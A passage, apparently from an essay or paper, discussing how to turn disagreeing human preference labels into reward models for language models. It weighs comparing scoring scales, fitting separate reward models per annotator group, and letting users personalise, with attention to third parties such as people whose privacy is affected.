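| labels without errors | 1 | response 1 |
| labels with Bradley–Terry errors | 2.1 | response 2 |
| willingness to pay, equal means | 5 | response 2 |
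| willingness to pay, second group pays a fifth as much | 1 | response 1 |

If every plausible scale favoured the same response, the developer would not need to choose between scales for that prompt. Where they differ, as they do here, accepting only the rankings that all of them support leaves the two responses unranked, and the model still has to produce a response. Testing several scales also costs money, especially if the developer trains a full language model for each. The developer can also leave out scales that give unwelcome results. It would be cheaper to fit several reward models first and look for prompts on which their rankings differ. Annotators could then spend more time on those prompts.

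A developer can also keep objectives separate by fitting a reward model for each group of annotators, or several models that together reproduce the disagreement in the labels. This preserves information that would be lost by pooling everyone's labels into one score. The system could then show a user asking about assisted dying both the frank answer and the cautious one. But someone has to decide how to group people, and an annotator who is young, religious and disabled may disagree with all the groups she could belong to. Someone also has to weight the objectives when the system can give only one answer or take only one action, and a developer who postpones that choice until then may leave it to an engineer working on the final product.

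The last option is to let the people affected choose. Users could pick the style of answer they want, or a system could learn their preferences from a few comparisons. If one user wants frankness and another wants caution, each can have it, and nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger. Halpern and colleagues note the worry that personalised models will narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Many people never change a default, so the developer's choice of default would still matter.

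Personal choice works best when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. A user who chooses a model with weak privacy limits may get better help finding an old acquaintance's address, but the acquaintance had no say in that choice. The people affected could vote on a common rule, but they would need a way to combine their votes. In the kidney data, each question involved two patients and one kidney, so no setting could have satisfied both patients.
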